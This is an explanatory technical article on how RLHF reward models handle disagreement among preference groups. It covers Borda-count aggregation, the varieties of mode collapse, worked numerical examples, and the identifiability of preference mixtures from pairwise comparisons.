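# Mode collapse and the representation of several preference groups in reward inference

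## What is inferred, and what it means to represent several groups

Reward inference estimates a reward function from human choices, rankings or demonstrations. A reward function assigns a number to each thing a system might do, with higher numbers for what people value more. Engineers then train an AI system to score well on the estimated function. The approach suits goals that people recognise easily but find hard to write down, such as giving a helpful answer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chat assistants.

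Most of this work assumes that everyone who supplies data shares one reward function. But people disagree, often systematically, about how long, blunt or cautious an answer should be and how it should treat a political question. An estimate from their pooled choices may represent several groups, blend their preferences into something nobody wants, or match the preferences of the largest group.

### From comparisons to a trained system

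*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Then they have the language model write many responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is normally a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. The language model that results from the last step, viewed as a rule for choosing what to do, is called the policy.

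*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adapted this sequence to deep learning, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. With between half an hour and five hours of this work per task, the system learned most of the tasks without access to the true score. After a language model's initial training, developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. Lambert describes RLHF as the part that brings in people's hard-to-quantify preferences about style and manner. If the reward model lacks a preference, the final system can reflect it only by accident, through habits that the language model already had.

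To get numbers out of choices, one has to assume something about how a person with given rewards chooses. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response a to response b at

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here r(a) is the reward of a, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a has reward 2 and b has reward 1, the gap is 1, and the person picks a with probability σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73 because only the gap matters, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

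Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the fitted gap r(a) − r(b) is 1, each vote for a has a loss of 0.31 and each vote for b has a loss of 1.31. If the model had only this pair to fit, the average loss would be lowest when the predicted share of votes for a equalled the recorded share.

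### Groups, and the running example

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users like detailed answers, 20% like short ones, and all of them want true answers. Truth is worth 3 units of reward to every user, and the preferred length is worth 2. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Response | Reward for the 80% who like detail | Reward for the 20% who like brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed and true | 5 | 3 |
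| Short and true | 3 | 5 |
| Detailed and false | 2 | 0 |
| Short and false | 0 | 2 |

These four responses make six possible pairs, and the two groups rank four of them the same way, because both prefer a true answer of the length they dislike to a false one of the length they like. They disagree only on the two pairs in which both responses are true or both are false, and only the length differs. These are divergent pairs, meaning pairs that two groups rank in opposite order.

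A preference group is a set of people whose choices the same reward function describes well. Such groups overlap, since they may agree on most comparisons, as these do, and one person may belong to several. A nurse who sides with the 20% on length may side with a majority on taxation, and the people who share her taste in style may not share her politics. One person's preferences can also vary with the situation. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry, and for this reason does not sort its data simply by who supplied it.

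Myers and colleagues write a population as a weighted mixture of reward functions. There are M of them, r₁ to r_M, with weights α₁ to α_M that add up to 1. Their own formula covers whole rankings; for a single pair it reduces to

P(a ≻ b) = α₁ σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + … + α_M σ(r_M(a) − r_M(b)).

In statistics a mode is a peak of a distribution. Here the distribution is over reward functions, and each of the M functions is a mode. The running example has two, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The weights are shares of the data, not of the public, so if the people who like brevity supplied half the comparisons, their weight would be 0.5. The number of modes can also be large. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) gives every annotator (a person who labels the comparisons) their own reward function, and uses an unobserved index for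 who labelled which pair. A few modes are then a summary of these individual functions, and the summary is accurate to the extent that people cluster.

### Disagreement is not inconsistency

Suppose a detailed answer and a short answer are both true. The detail group has a gap of +2 and picks the detailed answer with probability 0.88, while the brevity group has a gap of −2 and picks it with probability 0.12. Under the mixture, the pooled share for the detailed answer is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.73. The share would be the same if every user had a mild preference for detail, with a gap of +1. Pooled votes on this pair are therefore not enough to distinguish a population with one mild preference from one with two strong, opposed preferences.

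The two cases differ in how often the same person repeats an answer. If everybody has a gap of 1 and decides afresh each time, a person gives the same answer twice in about 61% of cases, compared with about 79% with the two camps. Inconsistency varies from one occasion to the next and averages out over many comparisons, whereas disagreement comes from differences between people, or at least between people in a given situation, so more data only make the estimate of the 80/20 split more precise.

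The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a single decision maker who perceives each option's reward plus a random error, r(a) + ε(a), and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula above follows exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also interprets the model as describing a noisy or unreliable labeller. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. These accounts concern one person's errors, but Kalra and colleagues point out that developers who apply the same formula to a crowd in effect treat disagreement among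 annotators as noise too.

How much this matters depends on what the minority loses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly (say 80%) from high-income families. Most of these high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while the low-income students lose advice they needed to see how they could afford college.

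Income here is a hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their deliberately broad definition includes who the annotator is, which instructions the annotator followed, and random error, which they model as another unseen variable. The mathematics therefore does not by itself distinguish disagreement from inconsistency, so someone has to decide which hidden variables are worth recovering. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make that choice explicit in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, where they write that they are concerned less with human irrationality than with divergence between users who may all be perfectly rational.

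### Four failures that share a name

Researchers use "mode collapse" for several different things, and the remedies differ.

Averaging is the failure in which opposed preferences cancel and the fitted reward describes no group. In the running example, a single reward function fitted to the pair of true answers scores the detailed one about 1 higher, although the real gaps are +2 for one group and −2 for the other. If the users had split evenly, the gap would be 0, and the reward model would score the two answers equally even though every user cares about length. Poddar and colleagues found that policies trained on averaged rewards in simulated tasks could fail by every group's standard at once.

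In the strict sense, mode collapse can occur only in a model meant to represent several groups. For example, a builder might fit two reward functions to the assistant's data and find that both favour detailed answers, so the 20% who prefer otherwise have no function of their own. A single reward function cannot collapse in this sense because it has only one mode from the start.

Posterior collapse is the form of mode collapse that occurs in reward models with a user vector, a list of numbers inferred from a person's past choices and given to the model as an extra input. The "posterior" is the estimate of this vector given those choices. After it collapses, the model can score detailed answers higher by the same margin for everyone, including a user who picked the short answer ten times out of ten. Kim and Kim (2026) say in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning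 from Human Feedback* that they were the first to report this in preference learning. In the method of Poddar and colleagues, they found that users with different tastes in pets formed separate clusters, but all types of user merged into one cluster on a harder set of prompts and responses. Kalra and colleagues have since observed the same failure in simulated control tasks, so it is not limited to language.

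Output collapse is a loss of variety in what the trained system produces, whatever its reward model represents. For example, the assistant sends everyone the same detailed essay, even though the reward model scores short answers correctly for the 20%. The last step of training can cause this on its own. Zeng and colleagues give the standard result that if training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that with no penalty, putting all the probability on the top-scoring answer is an optimal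 solution.

Measurements of output collapse are plentiful but give mixed results. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a drop from about 3.4 effectively distinct answers per prompt in the base model to about 1.8 after training, and to 1.3 on school mathematics. The drop on mathematics matters little because a sum has one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' outputs are more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data. Output variety is also poor evidence of whether a reward model represents several groups. An assistant could write a hundred quite different detailed answers even if its reward model did not represent people who prefer brevity at all.

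Papers use "mode collapse" and similar terms for different failures. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "mode collapse" for reduced diversity of samples, which is output collapse. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "preference mode collapse" for an image generator whose pictures look alike. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses the phrase for a system that asked eight users with quite different preferences the same three questions. A builder who reads that a technique fixes mode collapse should check which failure the experiment measured. For instance, changing the last training step does not fix a reward model that fails to represent a group.

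### Where the problem came from, and the decisions it leaves

The problem of representing several groups first appeared in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of reward inference that works from demonstrations of behaviour. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, estimated a separate reward function for each demonstration, linked only by shared prior assumptions. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sorted demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward function and weight. Their example was a driver who heads safely to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Their method needed the number of clusters in advance, but the method in Choi and Kim (2012), *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, did not. Myers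 and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to robots that learn from rankings, using the example of users who disagreed about which shelf a robot should put a banana on. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the problem to language models in 2023, where the annotators are many and usually anonymous.

Anyone building such a model today faces these decisions in roughly this order. The first is whether a single reward model is good enough, which depends on how it handles the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count. If a single model is not good enough, the comparisons must contain enough information to tell the groups apart. The next decision is how to represent the different preferences. The options are a separate reward function for each group, one function with a user vector, a few reward directions that users weight differently,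 or a single function that also estimates how widely people's rewards vary. The fitted model then needs a test for collapse before anyone trains a system on it. It makes sense to choose between one policy for everybody and a policy fitted to each user only after that test. A single policy requires some rule for settling the groups' conflicts.

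## What a single reward model does with conflicting preferences

Most developers fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons. When people disagree, a function fitted to enough data ranks responses by how often they win, so it adds up the groups' votes much as an election does.

### A ranking by share of wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons orders responses by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, the Borda count of a response is its average share of wins:

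BC(a) = (1/N) Σ P(a ≻ b), summed over all N responses b.

Here P(a ≻ b) is the pooled share of votes for a over b, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a model that can give each response any score.

The proof rests on one equation. At the best fit, no small change to any single score lowers the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives, for every response a,

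Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a ≻ c), with both sums over the other responses c.

The left side is the number of rivals that the model predicts a will beat, and the right side is the number that a beats in the data. Because σ rises with r(a), a response with a higher score has a higher predicted total. Predicted and actual totals match at the best fit, so a response with a higher score also won more often.

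Applied to the running example, with 80% of users liking detail and 20% liking brevity, the equation gives these values:

| Response | Share of wins against the other three | Fitted reward | Average of the users' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and true | 0.87 | 1.74 | 4.6 |
| Short and true | 0.67 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| Detailed and false | 0.33 | −0.74 | 1.6 |
| Short and false | 0.13 | −1.74 | 0.4 |

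The single model ranks the four responses as the 80% would, which is also the order of their average rewards. For the 20%, this ranking is wrong on the two pairs where the groups disagree and right on the other four. The fit also underestimates the value of truth, which is 3 for every user. The fitted gap between a true and a false answer of the same length is only about 2.5, because four scores cannot match all six pooled shares at once, so the disagreement over length affects the estimate for truth.

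The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to annotators whose differences are not in the reward model's input.

Later work has shown that the theorem depends on the model being able to score each response freely. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues, whose result Halpern and colleagues survey, proved that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator prefers. This can happen because the model isn't flexible enough to fit every comparison, and minimising the total loss may mean misordering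 a unanimous pair to fit others better. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. An ideal fit therefore ranks responses by Borda count, but a real one can do worse.

### Strong preferences count for little

A single reward model can go wrong even in the ideal case. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-admissions chatbot, including Pell Grant information has a higher average reward than omitting it but a lower Borda count, because most customers prefer answers without it.

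Invented numbers make the reversal easy to follow. Let 80% of customers prefer answer a, which omits the grant, by a reward gap of 1. The other 20% prefer answer b, which explains it, by a gap of 5. Then

P(a ≻ b) = 0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−5) = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586

fitted gap = log(0.586 / 0.414) = +0.35

average gap = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

The fitted model prefers a, although b has the higher average reward. Training can then magnify the mistake. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a over b by e^3.5, or about 33. Even if the low-income students preferred b by 50 instead of 5, which would lower the average gap to −9.2, the fitted gap would still be +0.34, because they can't choose b more than 100% of the time.

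Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by writing both quantities as averages over people. Average reward uses the reward that each person gives a response. Borda count uses the share of other responses that the person ranks below that response, which cannot exceed 1 however much the person cares. They do not consider this limit always a defect, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. In the Pell Grant example, however, the people with extreme preferences have a good reason for them.

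Two equal and opposite groups lose even more, because the reward model fits a gap of zero between the two answers however strongly the groups feel. Training on a zero gap leaves the relative odds of the answers as they were in the starting model, before any human feedback, even on a question that matters to everyone.

### When the fit agrees with average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions, in their Theorem 3.2, under which a reward model fitted to pooled preferences orders responses by average reward. They treat each person's reward for a response as the population average plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent from one response to the next, follow the same distribution for every response, and meet a mild technical condition that rules out unusual distributions. A response with a higher average then beats any third response at least as often as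 a response with a lower average does, and it wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two.

Ordinary noise meets this condition, but preference groups usually do not. In the running example, users who like detail sit 0.4 above the average on the detailed true answer and 0.4 below it on the short one, while users who like brevity sit 1.6 below on the detailed answer and 1.6 above on the short one. A user's deviation on one answer determines their deviation on the other, so the two are not independent. The fitted order still matched the average order, so the ranking can be right when the condition fails, but it is not guaranteed to be.

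No algorithm can guarantee finding the response with the higher average reward from pairwise comparisons alone. Theorem 3.4 of the paper proves this with two responses, *a* and *b*, and two imaginary populations. Everyone assigns a reward of 0 to *a*. In the first population, half the people give *b* a reward of 3 and half give it −1, so *b* averages +1. In the second, half give *b* a reward of 1 and half give it −3, so *b* averages −1. If people always pick the response they prefer, both populations split their votes 50/50. Any algorithm must therefore return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

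Halpern and colleagues confirm that the problem remains under the Bradley-Terry model, even though people in that model choose less consistently when the gap is small. In the Pell Grant example, a population in which everybody prefers a by 0.35 would choose a with the same probability, 0.586, as the 80/20 split, but its average gap would be +0.35 instead of −0.2.

Recent work asks how much average reward can be lost by relying on such data. According to Halpern and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues scale everyone's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let each person choose a over b with probability σ(s × gap), where the gap is that person's reward for a minus their reward for b. A larger s therefore means more decisive choices. The worst-case ratio of the best response's average reward to the Borda winner's is at least roughly s and at most a constant times s². With one comparison from each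 person, no method can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. These bounds apply to the least favourable population and do not predict a typical loss.

### The ranking depends on the competition

It would be natural to summarise all this by saying that a single reward model follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues have a counterexample. Three responses have these rewards:

- a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest.
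- b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, all of whom belong to the 40% who give a nothing.
- c is worth 2 to everybody.

Response a has the highest average reward and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But b beats c with 90%, which gives b a Borda count of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for a, so the fitted model ranks b first. Without c in the data, it would rank a first.

A single reward model can rank two responses differently depending on which other responses are in the dataset. Language models make this worse because they tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of unrelated ones. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the dataset, but this works only as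 well as the chosen measure of similarity.

The counterexample also shows why annotators may gain by lying, a known weakness of Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the 60% of annotators who love option a falsely report that they prefer c to b. The share of votes for b over c drops from 0.9 to 0.3, b's Borda count falls to 0.40, and a wins.

Many developers also change the voting rule unintentionally by keeping only the majority label when several annotators label the same pair. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry fit to such labels ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, known as the Copeland rule. This rule would rank response *a* first in the counterexample. In the running example, though, every label would match the choice of the 80%, and the preference for brevity would disappear from the data before anyone fitted a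 model.

### How far the fit lies from a smaller group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, bound the distance between a single reward model and the rewards of one group. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. Their Lemma 1 reads

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε (1 − η_u) / (4D).

- φ* is the list of weights that a single model learns from pooled data, and φ_u is the list that describes group u. The left side is the distance between the two.
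- η_u is group u's share of the data, so 1 − η_u is 0.8 for a group of 20%.
- ε measures how unusual group u is. It takes a reference group j and subtracts the largest distance between j and any group other than u from the distance between j and u. With two groups, ε is simply the distance between their choice probabilities.
- D is the greatest length that a response's list of features can have. The factor 4D limits how fast choice probabilities change with the weights, so a large difference in probabilities implies a large difference in weights.

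The pair of true answers in the running example shows where the factor 1 − η_u comes from. The groups choose the detailed answer with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, so ε is 0.76. The pooled share is 0.73, which is 0.61 (0.8 × 0.76) from the minority's probability and 0.15 (0.2 × 0.76) from the majority's.

Theorem 1 carries this distance over to the trained system:

alignment gap ≥ λ ε (1 − η_u) / (64 β² L D²).

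The alignment gap compares two policies, one trained on group u's rewards alone and the other on the pooled reward. Both are scored by u's reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As before, β is the weight of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy follow the wrong reward further. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it is positive only if every change in the reward model's weights alters some response's reward. L is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the policy gives to any response.

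These terms limit the theorem's usefulness to a builder. A language model has so many possible responses that L is enormous and the guaranteed gap is close to zero. The bound therefore supports the claim that small and unusual groups fare worse, but gives much weaker support for any estimate of how much worse. The printed formula is also slightly stronger than the proof supports. The last step squares Lemma 1, so ε (1 − η_u) should be squared too, which changes 0.61 to 0.37 for the pair above. The proof also assumes that the fitted model reproduces the pooled shares exactly, but the four-response example shows that it may not. An earlier version of the paper had a more serious error in the proof of Lemma 1. Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding it, and the published paper gives a corrected proof.

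Theorem 1, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, shows that one reward function fitted to pooled data cannot represent groups that differ in this way. It does not rule out a single policy that serves several groups acceptably. The same paper trains such a policy, using a separate reward model for each group and a max-min objective, which favours the worst-off group.

### What happens in experiments

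In their first test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, and a collection of film reviews. They generated preference data for two artificial groups, with 80% of the data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. After training on a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

This is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. The majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment, so a short positive review would have satisfied both. Borda count would rank such a review first, because only the minority has a preference between two equally positive reviews, and it prefers the shorter one. But the fitted reward for brevity would be small compared with the reward for sentiment, so training probably optimised for sentiment.

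Chakraborty and colleagues ran a second test with two groups whose preferences directly conflicted. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators. One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The researchers trained single reward models on different mixtures of the two groups, working from Tulu2-7B, a larger language model. The final column below gives their accuracies, reweighted to match the mixture in the training data.

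| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average at the training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the loss in minority accuracy happens between 1:1 and 2:1, where it drops below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The last column matters most to someone building a reward model. At 10:1, accuracy on held-out data with the same mixture as the training data would be 0.689, slightly higher than in the balanced case, even though the model gets most of the minority's comparisons wrong.

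The trained systems followed the same pattern. With GPT-4 as judge on 50 prompts, the system trained on majority and minority preferences at 10:1 beat the untrained Tulu2-7B in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The minority's figure was also about 45% for two other pairs of opposed preferences, over length and over friendliness. This suggests that training on pooled preferences left the smaller group with a worse assistant than no training, although 50 prompts and a simulated judge make the exact figures uncertain.

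Siththaranjan and colleagues tested conflicting objectives rather than people with conflicting preferences. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a system's safety training, the model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both. The model trained on both was less accurate at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model (68% against 73%).

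### An error that more data does not remove

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a general lower bound on the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model. If every group supplies at least some minimum share of the preferences on each prompt, the model has an error that grows with the differences between the groups, and neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same kind would remove it. For two equal groups with reward gaps of +2 and −2 between two responses, the best single model predicts a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69. A model given each voter's group would have a loss of 0.37.

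The formula as printed cannot be right for large disagreements. It measures the differences between groups by the variance of their reward gaps, which has no upper limit, but a model can keep its average loss to about 0.69 by always predicting 0.5. The qualitative claim still holds, but the problem it describes is missing information. On an anonymous vote between these two answers, a mixture of two reward models would also predict 0.5 and do no better. More reward functions help only if something, such as the prompt or the person's other choices, indicates which one applies.

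Experiments by Shen and colleagues support this. Their "groups" are rating criteria, such as correctness or humour, from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR. They compared a single reward model, a mixture with fixed weights, and their own method, which sets the weights from the prompt and a description of the criterion. The table shows accuracy averaged over criteria.

| Training data | Test data | Single model | Fixed-weight mixture | Weights set by context |
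|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| A pool of about 700,000 pairs | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

The single model failed badly only in the second row, where it scored 0.88 on humour but 0.33 on scientific rigour and 0.42 on factual accuracy. It had learned one side of a conflict and was worse than chance on the other. In the remaining rows it did about as well as the fixed-weight mixture. Shen and colleagues removed from the HelpSteer2 and RPR training data any pair on which all the criteria agreed, which makes conflict more common than in ordinary data.

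### When one reward model is the right choice

If people share the same preferences and differ only in how carefully they answer, pooling gives the right order. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out that the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit assumes identical annotators and equal noise. One remedy for unequal noise keeps a single reward function and gives each annotator u a reliability γ_u:

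P(u prefers a to b) = σ(γ_u (r(a) − r(b))).

If no annotator's γ is negative and at least one is positive, a response with a higher reward wins more often against every rival, so even a pooled fit orders responses correctly. However, it shrinks the gaps between rewards. If half the annotators have a gap of 2 and half guess at random, the higher-reward response wins 69% of pooled comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.8. Estimating each annotator's γ_u corrects for this by giving careless annotators less weight.

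The same correction does harm when people's preferences really differ. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) observes that Crowd-BT, an earlier reliability model, is in effect a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models with rewards r and −r. Someone who consistently prefers the opposite of what the majority prefers then looks like an unreliable worker. In the running example, a reliability model would probably rate the users who like brevity as somewhat careless and reduce their influence further.

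Pooling also works when the prompt already reveals the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this in the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a single model learned to score responses to those prompts by harmlessness and responses to the others by helpfulness. To create a real conflict, they had to relabel half the data with GPT-3.5 under the opposite objective. One model may therefore be enough when groups ask visibly different questions.

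Another reason to pool preferences in one reward model is that it needs no record of who made which choice and can learn from every comparison. A separate model trained only on a group that supplied 20% of the comparisons would have about 2.2 times as much random error in its estimates. If the group's preferences differ only slightly from everyone else's, that extra error can outweigh the benefit of modeling the group separately.

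Some developers may also want the results of Borda count, which, as Halpern and colleagues explain, favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. This is a defensible compromise for a system that must give everybody the same answer, though critics of the rule object that it rewards blandness.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether the disagreement is noise, which pooled votes alone cannot show. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how rewards vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the full mixture of preferences, but one is not.

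## Collecting comparisons from which groups can be told apart

Quite different populations can produce the same votes, and then no analysis can recover the groups, even with more votes of the same kind. The developer has to record more information with each vote, such as an ID for the voter, or ask a different kind of question.

### One label per person, and two

Suppose the users in the running example split evenly over length, so that half pick the more detailed of two true answers with probability 0.88 and half with probability 0.12. If each person labels one such pair and the developer pools the labels, the detailed answer wins 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.50 of the votes. Users who did not care about length would also split 0.50, so more votes would make the estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two populations.

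Now each person labels two similar pairs, and the developer records which labels came from the same person. Someone who likes detail or someone who likes brevity makes the same choice twice with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79. For an indifferent person, the probability is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50. With 100 people, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 29 points is easy to detect.

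The same calculation works for any population. Let p be one person's probability of choosing the detailed answer, and m the average of p over everybody. Then

agreement = m² + (1 − m)² + 2 Var(p).

The first two terms give the agreement if everyone had the same p, and Var(p), the variance of p across people, measures how much people differ. In the example, Var(p) is 0.145, so agreement is 0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79. Weak divisions are much harder to detect. With gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, agreement is only 53%, and it takes more than 1,000 people for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors.

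The agreement rates also differ between the 80/20 population and others that give the detailed answer the same share of the pooled votes:

| Population | Pooled share for the detailed answer | Two labels from one person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers detail (gap of 1) | 0.73 | 61% |
| 60% strongly prefer detail, 40% do not care about length | 0.73 | 67% |
| 80% strongly prefer detail, 20% strongly prefer brevity | 0.73 | 79% |

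The calculation assumes that a person's two choices are independent given their taste. People who see the same pair twice may remember their first choice, so similar pairs are better than identical ones. Some people also tend to click the left-hand answer, which looks like a stable preference unless the developer randomises the positions.

Two labels per person show that people differ, but not always how. Suppose 29% of users always choose detail, 29% always choose brevity and 42% are indifferent. The pooled share is again 0.50 and the agreement rate is again 79%. Four labels per person would barely distinguish this population from the two camps, because all four labels match for 63% of people here and for 60% in the two camps. Establishing how many groups there are can therefore take far more data than detecting that people disagree.

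### The claim that pooled comparisons are never enough

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), generalises the problem of the evenly split users. It argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, no number of pooled pairwise comparisons can determine both the groups' sizes and what each group prefers. A reward model can then fit the pooled data well and still mispredict every group.

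The supporting simulation has two groups with opposed preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled votes ended up with weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled votes and 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points. In a second run that varied how far apart the groups were, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08, when the groups barely differed, to 4.32.

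These numbers show that a single reward model hides conflict. The simulation, as the paper's abstract describes it, never fits a two-group model to the same votes, so it leaves open whether the conflict could be recovered. Showing that it can't be would take a mathematical argument.

The position paper also asks researchers to disclose four things:

- the make-up of the groups in their data
- the estimated preferences within each group, with their uncertainty
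- the size of the gap between what the data determine and what the model claims
- how much the results change with the assumed mixture.

The last item is the easiest to do with anonymous data. For the running example's two true answers, a developer could fit the 80/20 split and then the split of 60% who like detail and 40% who don't care. If both fit equally well, the choice between them came from the developer's assumptions. Measuring within-group error requires some record of which people belong to the same group.

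### What the theorems allow

A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Identifiability is strict if this holds for every mixture, and generic if there can be exceptions but preferences picked at random would have zero probability of being among them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that two-group Bradley-Terry mixtures are generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise votes if there are at least five options. This contradicts the position paper's claim in its general form. With n options, the unknowns are the n − 1 reward gaps in each group and the group share, or 2n − 1 in total. The data supply one pooled vote share for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in total. Four options give six shares for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five options give ten shares for nine unknowns. The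 developer must collect votes on every pair, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states in its review of these results.

The exceptions matter more than the word "generic" suggests. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that two equal groups with exactly opposite reward functions give a pooled share of 0.5 on every pair, whatever the pairs are. Unequal groups do not escape the problem. Because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, for any gap x

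0.8 σ(x) + 0.2 σ(−x) = 0.6 σ(x) + 0.4 × 0.5.

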